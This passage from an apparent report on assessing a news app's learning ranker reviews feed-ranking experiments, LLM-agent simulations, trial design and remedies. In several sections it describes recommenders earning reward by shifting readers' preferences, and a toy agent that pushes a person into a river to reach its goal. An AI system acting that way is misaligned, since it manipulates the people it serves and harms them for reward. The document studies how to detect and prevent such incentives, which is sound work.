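Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies in deliberately extreme forms. Showing strangers' posts in chronological order spread attention much more evenly, and the most popular agent's followers fell from an average of 203 to 56. But agents still mostly followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and reduced same-side follows to about 87% of the total, but attention became slightly more concentrated. Showing agents more posts from the other party changed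 little.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. They argue that people repost what provokes them, reposts determine who gains followers, and followers determine what people see next. The basic version does not quite support this, because half of each timeline consisted of popular posts, a simple form of ranking by engagement. The chronological version is better evidence, since the political camps remained without that ranking. If the explanation is right, replacing a ranker would fix less than the ranker's critics hope. But this loop would hardly apply to the news app, which has no followers or reposts.

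The main objection to such simulations is that an agent prompted to act as a strong Republican may act out a stereotype, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how partisans behave online. The simulation would then partly reproduce its training data. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they were presumably trained on similar text. Larooij and Törnberg, who had earlier written a critical review of the method, acknowledge that the agents are black boxes with built-in biases and are hard to calibrate against real data. They call their findings a starting point. Their simulation also leaves out whether users enjoy the platform, so it cannot show who would leave.

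Comparing a simulation with a study of people helps validate only the result compared. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, exposed 13,835 agents to real posts from X and tested three ways to increase engagement with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The researchers compared a different intervention, adding more news, with a study of people and found effects in the same direction. The result for moving news up the feed still needs to be checked against human data.

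### When the system can make the items

A ranker can only choose from what people have published. If the news app's policy learned that anger about parking charges brought a certain reader back, it would still need someone to write about parking charges. A system that generates articles could produce several versions for that reader the same evening. It would be more like the chatbots that learned to please particular users than like the present ranker. The logs would contain none of its articles, so past data would be of little use for estimating their effects.

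An app that generates content can also select more strongly, because it has more versions to choose from. Suppose it writes ten versions of every headline and their effects on return visits follow a normal distribution. If the app can identify the best version, that version will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Readers would then see more of whatever the reward favours, even if the generator itself never learned anything.

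Feeds made entirely by AI became mass-market products in autumn 2025. Meta added Vibes, a feed of short AI videos, to its Meta AI app, and about a week later OpenAI launched its Sora video app in the United States and Canada (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app (eWeek, *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Meta Challenges Sora With Standalone Vibes App* quotes Meta as saying that use had been growing steadily, but this does not show whether such a feed changes its users or its rivals' content.

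AI-generated items also enter ordinary feeds, and they keep getting easier to make. *After One-Click Video* (October 2026) cites reports from that autumn that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could make explainer videos on request. A surge in such videos could crowd out better ones, because a platform can give new items only a limited number of trial views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform can test 1,000 uploads a day and receives 1,000, of which 100 are good. If uploads triple, none of the extra ones is good and the platform picks which to test at random, it will test only about 33 good ones. One response is to limit volume, as Amazon did when it restricted authors to three self-published books a day after concerns about AI.

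*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that established publishers have so far put out moderately fewer new articles on their sites, while adding more images, video and interactive features that language models could not easily copy. The news app should therefore look for a surge in text among new suppliers first.

### Several rankers and one reader

The news app's ranker would learn while rival rankers were learning too. Suppose a reader uses two apps (the numbers are invented). If both favour solid reporting, the reader opens each on 11 days a month. If only one switches to showing quarrels, the reader opens it on 14 days and the other on 8. If both switch, the reader opens each on 10. Each ranker earns more reward by showing quarrels whatever the other does, so both learn to show them and both end up with fewer visits than at the start. A test inside one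 app would show a gain of three days because it would not count the days the rival lost.

Competition could also protect readers. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, ranking by engagement can leave readers with almost no benefit, so a rival could win them over by offering a little more. The outcome depends on whether quarrels attract readers faster than they drive them away. Researchers would need data from both companies to find out.

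Competition also limits how much a small app can influence the supply of articles. A newspaper usually writes an article once and offers it on every platform. If 2% of its readers come through the news app and 30% through Facebook, it will write to suit Facebook's ranking, and a change in that ranking could alter the articles in the news app more than the app's own ranker does. The assessor should ask the main suppliers where their readers come from before making a forecast.

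### Dated predictions for the news app

A useful prediction names a group of creators, the signal they will optimize for, a quantity and a date. A warning that "journalism will suffer" is too vague to be proved wrong. For a launch on 1 March 2027, the assessor might write the following (the figures are invented).

| Creators | Signal they will chase | Quantity | Now | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
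| Regional newspapers | Views per article in the app's daily report | Quarrel stories per 100 articles supplied | 5 | 7 by 1 September 2027 |
| Small outlets that cover courts | Monthly payments from the app | Outlets supplying a court report every week | 40 | 30 or fewer by 1 March 2028 |
| Columnists | Readers who return for the next column | Share of columns that belong to a series | 4% | 8% by 1 June 2027 |
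| New suppliers that use AI | Views per version of a story | Near-duplicates per 1,000 articles | 10 | 50 by 1 September 2027 |

The assessor can estimate the first figure from a past change. Suppose stories about quarrels make up 5% of the candidate articles and filled 5% of the places in the feed under the old ranker, but fill 20% under the new one. Each quarrel story then gets 4.75 times as many places as any other article. Suppose also that after an earlier change gave a subject 1.5 times its usual views, newspapers published 10% more stories about it within six months. If supply follows a power of relative views, that power is ln 1.1 / ln 1.5, or about 0.235. Under the new ranker, the number of quarrel stories would then grow by a factor of 4.75^0.235, or about 1.44, from 5 to about 7 per 100 articles. Halving or doubling the power gives a range of 6 to 10.

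An election could produce the same rise, so the assessor also needs a comparison group, such as similar newspapers that do not supply the app. If quarrels rise from 5 to 7 in both groups, the ranker probably did not cause the increase. Not every predicted change is harmful; readers may well like a series of columns about the council's budget.

A small trial before launch cannot test these predictions. If a newspaper gets 20% of its readers through the app and the trial covers 5% of the app's users, only 1% of the newspaper's readers have the new ranker. Even if those readers opened twice as many stories about quarrels, total views of such stories would rise by about 1%, too little for any editor to reassign a reporter.

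## Running and reading experiments on real users

The forecasts for the news app rest on assumptions about how readers respond to what they see. A trial replaces some of those assumptions with measurements. The app gives the new ranker to a random sample of readers and leaves the rest on the old one. Because the split is random, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference too large to be luck comes from the ranker.

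### A trial in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad ranker by expanding the trial in stages. The table shows one possible plan for the news app.

| Stage | Who gets the new ranker | Length | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Nobody; both groups keep the old one | 2 weeks | Faults in the random assignment or the measurements | Anything about the new ranker |
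| Safety check | 1% of readers | 2 weeks | Crashes, complaints, a collapse in visits | Small or slow effects |
| Main trial | 10% of readers | 3 months | Changes in readers' interests and opinions | Later effects; effects on other readers and on suppliers |
| Regional trial | Everyone in some regions | 6 months | Effects that pass between readers; some response from local newspapers | Changes in national newspapers |
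| Launch | Everyone except a holdout | A year or more | Slow effects on individual readers | Effects that also reach the holdout |

Slow effects can reverse an early result. In the YouTube and Facebook tests of quality rules described earlier, the effect on users' activity changed direction between the first month and later measurements. Opinions may take even longer to change. A reader who tries a new kind of article out of curiosity in the first week may also have lost interest by the tenth.

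Readers also influence one another, which statisticians call spillover or interference. Suppose the new ranker raises hostility among its own readers by 0.05 standard deviations (SD). These readers then write angrier comments, which everyone sees. The comments would raise everyone's hostility by another 0.04 SD if all readers had the new ranker, and by 0.02 if half did. In a trial on half the readers, hostility would rise by 0.07 in the group with the new ranker and by 0.02 in the other group, so the trial would measure a difference of 0.05. A full launch would raise hostility by 0.09. A larger trial doesn't help, because the difference between the groups stays at 0.05 whatever share of readers gets the new ranker.

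A partial trial can also miss changes in who gets attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed given to different shares of users. In the model, people engage less on average without ranking but spread their engagement more evenly over the accounts they already follow. An account's owner would notice this change only if many followers had the new feed.

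Suppliers will hardly react to a small trial either, for the reason given earlier. A regional trial works better for a local newspaper, because most of its readers on the app may be in one region. The app could also repeat the Twitter test that randomly raised some authors' ranking scores, but record what those authors then publish as well as how much.

### Switching ranking off and on

The largest public trials compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological order during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but there was no measurable change in their political attitudes or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party). The trial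 could reliably detect effects on polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, so it is good evidence against a moderate effect from a few months without ranking.

Everyone in that trial had already used a ranked feed, perhaps for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that if ranking changes people early and the change lasts, switching it off will have no visible effect. They therefore tested switching ranking on as well as off. In summer 2023 they recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. About 24% were using the chronological feed and the rest were using the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

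Of these, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and comparing those who stayed with those who moved gives the effect of switching ranking on. The other 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, and the same comparison among them gives the effect of switching it off. The table lists the main results in standard deviations (SD). Positive figures for opinions mean a shift towards conservative views.

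| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

None of the effects of switching off the ranked feed was statistically significant. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

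The effects of switching on and switching off differ, though one being statistically significant and the other not would not be enough to show this. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the two figures for the opinion index would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of roughly 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.04 to 0.21.

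### The role of newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while ranking is on. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts a user does not follow, and in 2023 it favoured conservative political activists over traditional news outlets. Some users followed those activists. A follow lasts until the user cancels it, so the activists' posts keep appearing after a user switches back to the chronological feed.

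The best support comes from participants' chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had moved to the ranked feed contained a larger share of posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was 9 percentage points, or 60%. The chronological feed has no ranking, so the difference came from the accounts people followed. Switching ranking off produced no comparable change. However, only a few hundred participants supplied this data.

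The paper claims only that the followed accounts help to explain the asymmetry. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, treats them as the full explanation in its announcement, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026). People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers also did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. And some participants may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already moved.

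The direction of the shift may be particular to X in 2023. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be conservative content in that setting. Elsewhere it could promote other views.

In the news app, the equivalents of a follow are readers' subscriptions to columnists, their notifications for topics, and their record of clicks, which the ranker uses as part of its state. If the owner withdrew the new ranker after three months, all of these would remain and affect what the old ranker showed next.

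### Changing particular posts or recommendations

Switching users between two whole feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) changed one kind of content. A browser extension intercepted the ranked X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

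After three days without changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number participants saw by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which increased the number they saw by 23%. Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

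Ratings were 2.11 degrees warmer than in the control group when feeds showed fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 degrees colder when they showed more. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), but the results support each other because two separate experiments with opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. In short surveys inside the feed during the experiments, the differences were similar, at 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. Participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and about 5 points more in the second. The effects on emotions were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment, so they could not tell whether the change in attitudes persisted. Their participants were partisan users on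 desktop computers whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either one of five redesigned rankers or the usual feeds over six months. They found that the redesigned rankers reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 SD.

Video recommendations have had less effect on opinions in short tests. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four recommendations. Some people's sets had two videos that agreed with the one they had just seen, and other people's had three. Participants watched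 up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people chose but hardly moved their opinions. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points in liberals' choices and fell by 12 points in conservatives' choices. These experiments could reliably detect opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 and one group of moderates moved 0.05 in a conservative direction. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by giving people a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or did not. Becoming more extreme had no detectable effect.

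Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. They held the supply of videos largely fixed, and their recommendations did not adapt to a person's viewing history. A system that learns which videos each user responds to could have a different effect.

### How the results fit together

| Study | What changed | Length of exposure | Effect on opinions or hostility |
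|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, on Facebook and Instagram | About 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on or off, on X | 7 weeks | Opinions moved 0.12 SD when on; no change in hostility |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile posts on X | 7 days | Hostility changed by 2 to 2.5 degrees, measured a day later |
| Liu and colleagues | Slant of video recommendations | About 23 minutes | Little or none |

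Neither of the two studies that switched ranking off found a change in opinions. This is the expected result if newly followed accounts preserve the earlier effects of ranking, so the finding from switching ranking on does not contradict the Facebook and Instagram result.

The two studies on X are harder to reconcile, since only one found a change in hostility. The most likely reason is that they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of the most hostile posts, while the other study compared the ranked feed with the chronological one. Those feeds differ in many ways, and some of the differences may cancel out. Timing may also matter. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that people felt colder towards political opponents right after reading ranked tweets, but that immediate reaction may not build up over seven weeks. Opinions on a current issue, such as the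 war in Ukraine, are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party that someone has opposed for decades.

These studies all test ranked feeds, but none isolates reinforcement learning or varies the horizon. The ranked feed on X differs from the chronological one in its candidate posts, its scoring and its rules, so an effect of switching it on could come from any of these differences. The results give the assessor of the news app a rough idea of how much a feed can affect people in a few weeks, but they can't be used to estimate how much a 30-day reward would add to that effect.

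### A trial that changes only the horizon

The missing experiment would compare two versions of the app's new ranker. Both would receive a reward when a user returns the next day, but the short-horizon version would use a discount factor of 0 and the long-horizon version would use 0.99 over 30 days. The engineers would keep everything else the same, including the training logs, the neural network, the candidate articles, the editorial rules and the amount of random exploration.

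A third group would stay on the old click predictor. Comparing it with the short-horizon group gives the combined effect of the new reward and the new method. Comparing the two new versions gives the effect of the horizon. Without the short-horizon group, the owner might credit planning ahead with an improvement that came from rewarding visits instead of clicks.

For the first three months, neither version should retrain on data from the trial. If both retrained on pooled data, each would learn from reader behaviour that the other had influenced. In a second phase, each version could retrain on its own readers' behaviour alone. Their data would then differ only because of the difference in horizon, and the trial would include the feedback loop that the app would have after launch.

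The groups see different articles, so clicks alone cannot show whether their preferences have shifted. On certain days, the app can place the same ten headlines, in the same positions, in every reader's feed. If the long-horizon group clicks 14% of the political headlines in this common set and the short-horizon group clicks 12%, something about the readers has changed. Surveys would measure what clicks don't, such as opinions, hostility and knowledge of the week's events. At the end of the experiment, the app could move half of the long-horizon group to the short-horizon version and keep measuring to find out whether any change lasts.

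The number of readers needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where n is the number of people per group and d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

| Effect to detect | Survey answers per group | If earlier answers explain half the variation | Readers to invite per group if 20% answer |
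|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 545 | 5,450 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 3,140 | 31,400 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,700 | 87,200 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 19,600 | 196,000 |

Detecting an effect one-sixth as large takes a sample 36 times as large. The third column shows the smaller sample needed if the app also surveys the same people before the trial, because their earlier answers account for much of the variation between them. The last column uses the sample size needed without that earlier survey.

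Planning for an effect of 0.12 would be optimistic. That figure comes from switching on an entire ranking system, and changing only the horizon should have a smaller effect. It also comes from a study with about 600 people per group, and significant effects found in studies of that size are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. To detect an effect of 0.04, the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval, the trial would need about 9,800 answers per group. Even an effect of 0.02 could matter, because it would reach 0.24 in a year if the same amount were added every month. It might equally level off, and a longer trial would be needed to find out.

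How large an effect a near-zero result can rule out depends on the sample size. If the estimate is exactly zero, the confidence interval extends about 0.08 in each direction with 1,090 answers per group, and about 0.014 with 39,200. The report on the trial should give this range instead of "no effect".

Adding more readers does not remove the variation between training runs. No two runs produce quite the same policy, so a single pair of policies trained with different horizons could differ by luck. Suppose policies from different runs vary in their effect on hostility by 0.02 SD. To detect a horizon effect of the same size, the engineers would need at least 16 runs of each version, however many readers took part. The owner may care only about the one policy it plans to launch, in which case a single run is enough, but the result would be weak evidence about long horizons in general.

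Outsiders can rarely run such a trial. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people even for half-hour sessions. Companies have the users, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that they usually keep their experiments secret. The paper proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can supply their own recommender to real users. A horizon trial would be possible there in principle, although the volunteers might generate too little data to train a deep RL system.

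### Long holdouts and whole communities

A holdout lets the assessor keep measuring after launch. The app might leave 2% of readers on the old ranker for two years and survey both groups every three months. If the app collects ten times as many answers from readers on the new ranker, it needs only about 21,600 from the holdout to detect a difference of 0.02 SD, which is fewer than it would need from each group in an evenly split trial.

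The company has to set the holdout aside before launch. If it waits a year and then moves some readers back to the old feed, it will measure the effect of switching off, which on X was very different from the effect of switching on.

A holdout also becomes a less reliable comparison over time. The old ranker needs retraining to keep up with the news, and engineers should retrain it only on the holdout's clicks, because the new ranker has influenced everyone else's. If the new ranker drives away people who dislike quarrels, those who remain will look more contented than the original group, so the app should invite everyone it originally assigned, including people who have deleted the app, to take the surveys. The holdout also sees any changes the new ranker causes in readers' comments and in what newspapers publish.

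Randomising whole communities deals with part of this problem. The app could choose towns at random and give the new ranker to nobody in some, half the readers in others and everyone in the rest. In the earlier example about angry comments, hostility would be 0.09 SD higher in the towns where everyone had the new ranker than in those where nobody did. In the half-and-half towns, hostility among readers still on the old ranker would be 0.02 SD higher than in the towns where nobody had the new one, which measures the spillover directly. This works only if people mostly read comments from their own town. If they argue with people across the country, the app needs to randomise groups of people who talk to each other instead.

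The price is a larger sample, because people in one town resemble each other. If the app surveys m readers per town and the correlation between two readers in the same town is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 500 readers per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between readers in the same town, the required sample grows by a factor of about 6. Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD would take about 6,500 readers in 13 towns per group. Detecting 0.02 SD would take 235,000 readers in 470 towns per group, which is more than a small news app has. The regional trial can therefore detect large spillovers but not small ones.

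### Short-term measures that stand in for long-term ones

The owner will not want to wait two years for an answer. Analysts sometimes use a short-term measure, called a surrogate, to predict the later outcome. They use older data to learn how behaviour in the first month relates to, say, hostility after a year, then apply that relationship to the first month of the new trial. If each extra quarrel story a day was associated with 0.01 SD more hostility a year later in the older data, and the new ranker adds two such stories a day, the predicted rise in hostility is 0.02 SD.

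This calculation is valid only if the ranker affects the later outcome solely through the short-term measure, and if the relationship between that measure and the outcome is the same under the new ranker as under the old one. The example could fail the first condition because the new ranker may also remove court reports, which the calculation ignores. It could fail the second because people who read many quarrel stories in the past may have done so because they were already hostile, in which case adding such stories to other readers' feeds would have less effect than estimated from the old data.

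The experiments on X and on the YouTube-style site give some idea of which measures to trust. Clicks would have been a poor stand-in for opinions on the video site, where people's choices changed by 6 to 12 percentage points but their opinions barely changed. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, anger inside the feed would have been a poor guide to emotions after the experiment. Newly followed accounts look more promising as a measure because they last and changed along with opinions in the X experiment, but one study on one platform is not enough to validate them.

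The best way to check a short-term measure is against a past trial that ran long enough to record the long-term result too. Engineers can use the first month's data to predict the one-year result, then compare the prediction with what happened. They need several such trials, ideally including one in which the short-term and long-term effects went in opposite directions. Even a measure that passes this check will become less reliable if engineers add it to the reward. A policy rewarded for getting readers to follow more columnists will learn to increase follows in ways unrelated to whether readers value those columnists.

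### Consent and when to stop

The academic studies on X asked for participants' consent first. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants up to $10 and assigned them only to settings that any X user could choose. Piccardi and colleagues let people withdraw at any time without penalty. They showed one group more hostile posts than usual and defended this by saying the posts were already circulating on X. That argument would be weaker for the news app, because its long-horizon ranker might produce sequences of articles that no reader has seen before.

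Asking for consent can bias an experiment's results. People who agree to take part may be more trusting or more interested in politics than those who refuse, and telling them the hypothesis could affect their answers. The app can reduce the second problem by explaining the risks without revealing the hypothesis. It could tell readers that for three months it will order articles in a new way, that this may affect what they read and how they feel about it, and that they can leave with one tap. Afterwards it should explain what it tested and what it found. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension had no noticeable effect on their experience, so readers may not notice a change they would object to, and the app cannot count on them to opt out in time.

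Consent covers only the person who gives it. In a regional trial, the new ranker could affect neighbours who never installed the app. A review board with members from outside the company could consider these neighbours' interests before the trial starts.

The assessor should write down in advance the stopping rules and who has the authority to apply them. Otherwise the owner may explain away a bad week, or end the trial in a good one. Repeatedly checking the results also creates false alarms. If the assessor looks at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, a harmless ranker has about a 19% chance of failing. Requiring significance at about the 1% level at each look brings the overall risk back to 5%. The assessor may prefer a looser threshold for harm than for benefit, because stopping a good ranker only delays the company by a few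 months, while continuing with a bad one harms readers.

Averages are a weak basis for such rules. If 2% of readers are especially vulnerable, a main trial with 39,200 people per group includes about 784 of them per group. The trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.14 SD among these readers, but that effect would add less than 0.003 SD to the average for everyone. The rules should therefore name the groups to watch, such as readers who already spend hours a day on political quarrels, and count serious individual complaints as well as survey scores.

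Stopping a trial does not undo its effects on readers, so the news app should save each participant's subscriptions, notification settings and click record before it begins. When the trial ends, the app can show participants which of these have changed and offer to restore the old ones.

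## Changing the reward or the training to reduce the risk

If the tests or the trial of the news app reveal a problem, the owner can still launch a changed version of the ranker. Engineers can shorten its horizon, remove the reward it gains by changing readers, limit what it shows over a month, or change what counts as reward. The app can also let readers state what they want. Researchers and companies have tried some of these remedies on real feeds and others only in simulations.

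### Shortening the horizon

Engineers can lower the discount factor. In the earlier two-topic feed, the recommender stopped giving up clicks to build interest in topic B once the factor fell below about 0.67. With a discount factor of zero, the news app's ranker would count only whether a reader returns the next day. An article could still increase that reward by changing the reader's preferences overnight, but one day leaves little time for that.

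Preferences would still drift, as they did under the myopic recommenders in the forecasting simulations. Engineers could also bring the long horizon back by accident if they chose between versions of the ranker by comparing 30-day visits. The ranker would also fail to account for some lasting value, such as the trust a reader gains from a month of solid reporting.

Pinterest's engineers kept some of that value by looking for early signs of it. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, they studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The engineers compared how often each person took various actions per item shown on the day before the change with that person's usual rate. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth were associated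 with becoming more active, while sampling many subjects lightly was associated with the opposite. A ranker can learn from such signals within a single session.

These are correlations, and a short horizon does not rule out rewarding changes in people's interests, because a short-term signal can itself favour them. One of Pinterest's rewards doubled the training weight of items that people engaged with and that were unlike any of their existing interests. The share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest then rose by 0.18%, a change many people would welcome.

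### Ignoring reward gained through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to keep the long horizon. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A reader's political interests are an example. Their method trains the system as if its choices had no effect on the delicate part.

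Let U be the total reward, a the list the ranker is considering, and d a default list. Z(a) stands for the reader's interests as they would develop after a, and Z(d) for the same interests after d. Ordinary RL chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z(a))]

while the path-specific objective is

E[U(a, Z(d))]

For the news app, the calculation would work as follows:

1. Choose a default, such as the lists a chronological feed would show.
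2. Simulate how the reader's interests would develop over 30 days under the default.
3. For each candidate list, simulate the reader's visits, but insert the interests from step 2.
4. Train the policy to maximise the resulting reward.

The table shows the effect on one decision, with invented numbers of expected visits.

| Top article | Interests respond to the list | Interests follow the default |
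|---|---|---|
| Court report | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Political quarrel | 11.4 | 10.9 |

Ordinary RL picks the story about the quarrel, but half a visit of that story's total number of visits comes from making the reader more interested in politics. Without that half visit, the court report would have the higher total.

The preference-shift penalty from the forecasting method lowers the score of any policy that moves readers away from a safe path. A path-specific objective has no such penalty, so the ranker can still respond when readers change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, with a person blocking the short route. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long route and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the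 path-specific agent takes the short route.

The same flexibility has a drawback in a feed. Suppose random exploration makes a reader more interested in quarrels. If the engineers update the ranker's record of the reader's interests every day, the ranker will treat the new interest as given and choose posts to match it.

Everything depends on step 2, which needs a model of how preferences would otherwise move. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three versions.

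| Source of the reader's interests | What the engineers need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated default policy | A ranker they trust and a good user model | The user model responds wrongly to the default |
| A rule for how interests usually move | Knowledge of ordinary changes over time | The rule misses an election |
| Interests fixed at a chosen date | A record or estimate from that date | Readers change, and the record goes out of date |

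Kasirzadeh and Evans object to the last approach because the system would still rely on a reader's old preferences. A reader who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting little of it. Experiments also cannot determine the right values, because the app cannot show a reader one list and observe the visits they would make with the interests that a different list would have produced. Beyond a single step, engineers therefore have to rely on assumptions built into a simulation.

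Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news feed built by Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. All three versions worked about equally well and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes an incentive to change users, so it makes a system safe only if the system's unplanned effects are harmless.

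The engineers also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, users' loyalty did not count as delicate, on the grounds that a feed may fairly earn loyalty through good service. With the same choice, the news app's ranker could still gain by getting users to visit out of nervous habit.

### Limits that apply over weeks

A company can instead state its long-term goals directly. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets targets for what a feed shows over days, weeks or months, and lets the ranker maximise engagement each time it ranks. They argue that end-to-end RL hides important decisions and makes user tampering more likely, whereas a manager can understand a target such as "half of all plays go to local artists".

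Their objective for the whole period is

Σ u(aₜ) − φ × max(0, τ − Σ c(aₜ))

where u is the value of each list to the user, c is its progress towards the target, τ is the target and φ is the penalty for each unit of shortfall. The difficulty is that the ranker has to choose today's list without knowing tomorrow's articles.

One solution raises the scores of the favoured items in proportion to how far the feed has fallen behind its target. Suppose a news app is meant to give local court reports 30,000 places over 30 days. After ten days it should have given them 10,000 but has given them only 8,000. If each missing place adds 0.00002 to a court report's score, the shortfall of 2,000 adds 0.04. A report that scored 0.10 now scores 0.14 and ranks above a story about a quarrel that scores 0.12. The extra score disappears once the feed catches up.

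Brantley and colleagues compared this method with two others. The first treated every step as if it were the deadline and gave up far more engagement than necessary. The second predicted how much progress later steps would bring. Forecasting gave no advantage on data from the video app Kuaishou. It helped on television data, where the target was to double the exposure of a late-night channel, because the method could delay recommending the channel until the hours when people wanted to watch. The news app would benefit from forecasting in the same way, because courts rarely sit at weekends. All these tests used recorded or artificial data, and none measured how live users responded.

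A limit on exposure also does not guarantee the outcome the company cares about, because readers can become more hostile even if quarrels never exceed the cap. A feed can also meet an overall cap while a small group of readers still sees many quarrels, so the app also needs a limit for each reader. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar work at YouTube, which tried to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users most exposed to it instead of for the average user.

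### Adding surveys and quality ratings

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a live trial in which Facebook asked a random sample of people how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict the answers, and added the predictions to its ranking. Of the videos that the older rules classed as good matches, 48.3% were good matches according to the surveys. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%.

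In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model that predicted next-day return increased its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth the person's time, or matched their interests, did not help significantly. In a 14-day live test, the ranker promoted videos with a high predicted answer and demoted those with a low one. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

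The survey about returning therefore predicts retention better, but it is a worse safeguard for the news app. The assessor worries that the app might bring readers back by changing them. If the app has drawn a reader into political quarrels, she can truthfully answer that more quarrels would bring her back.

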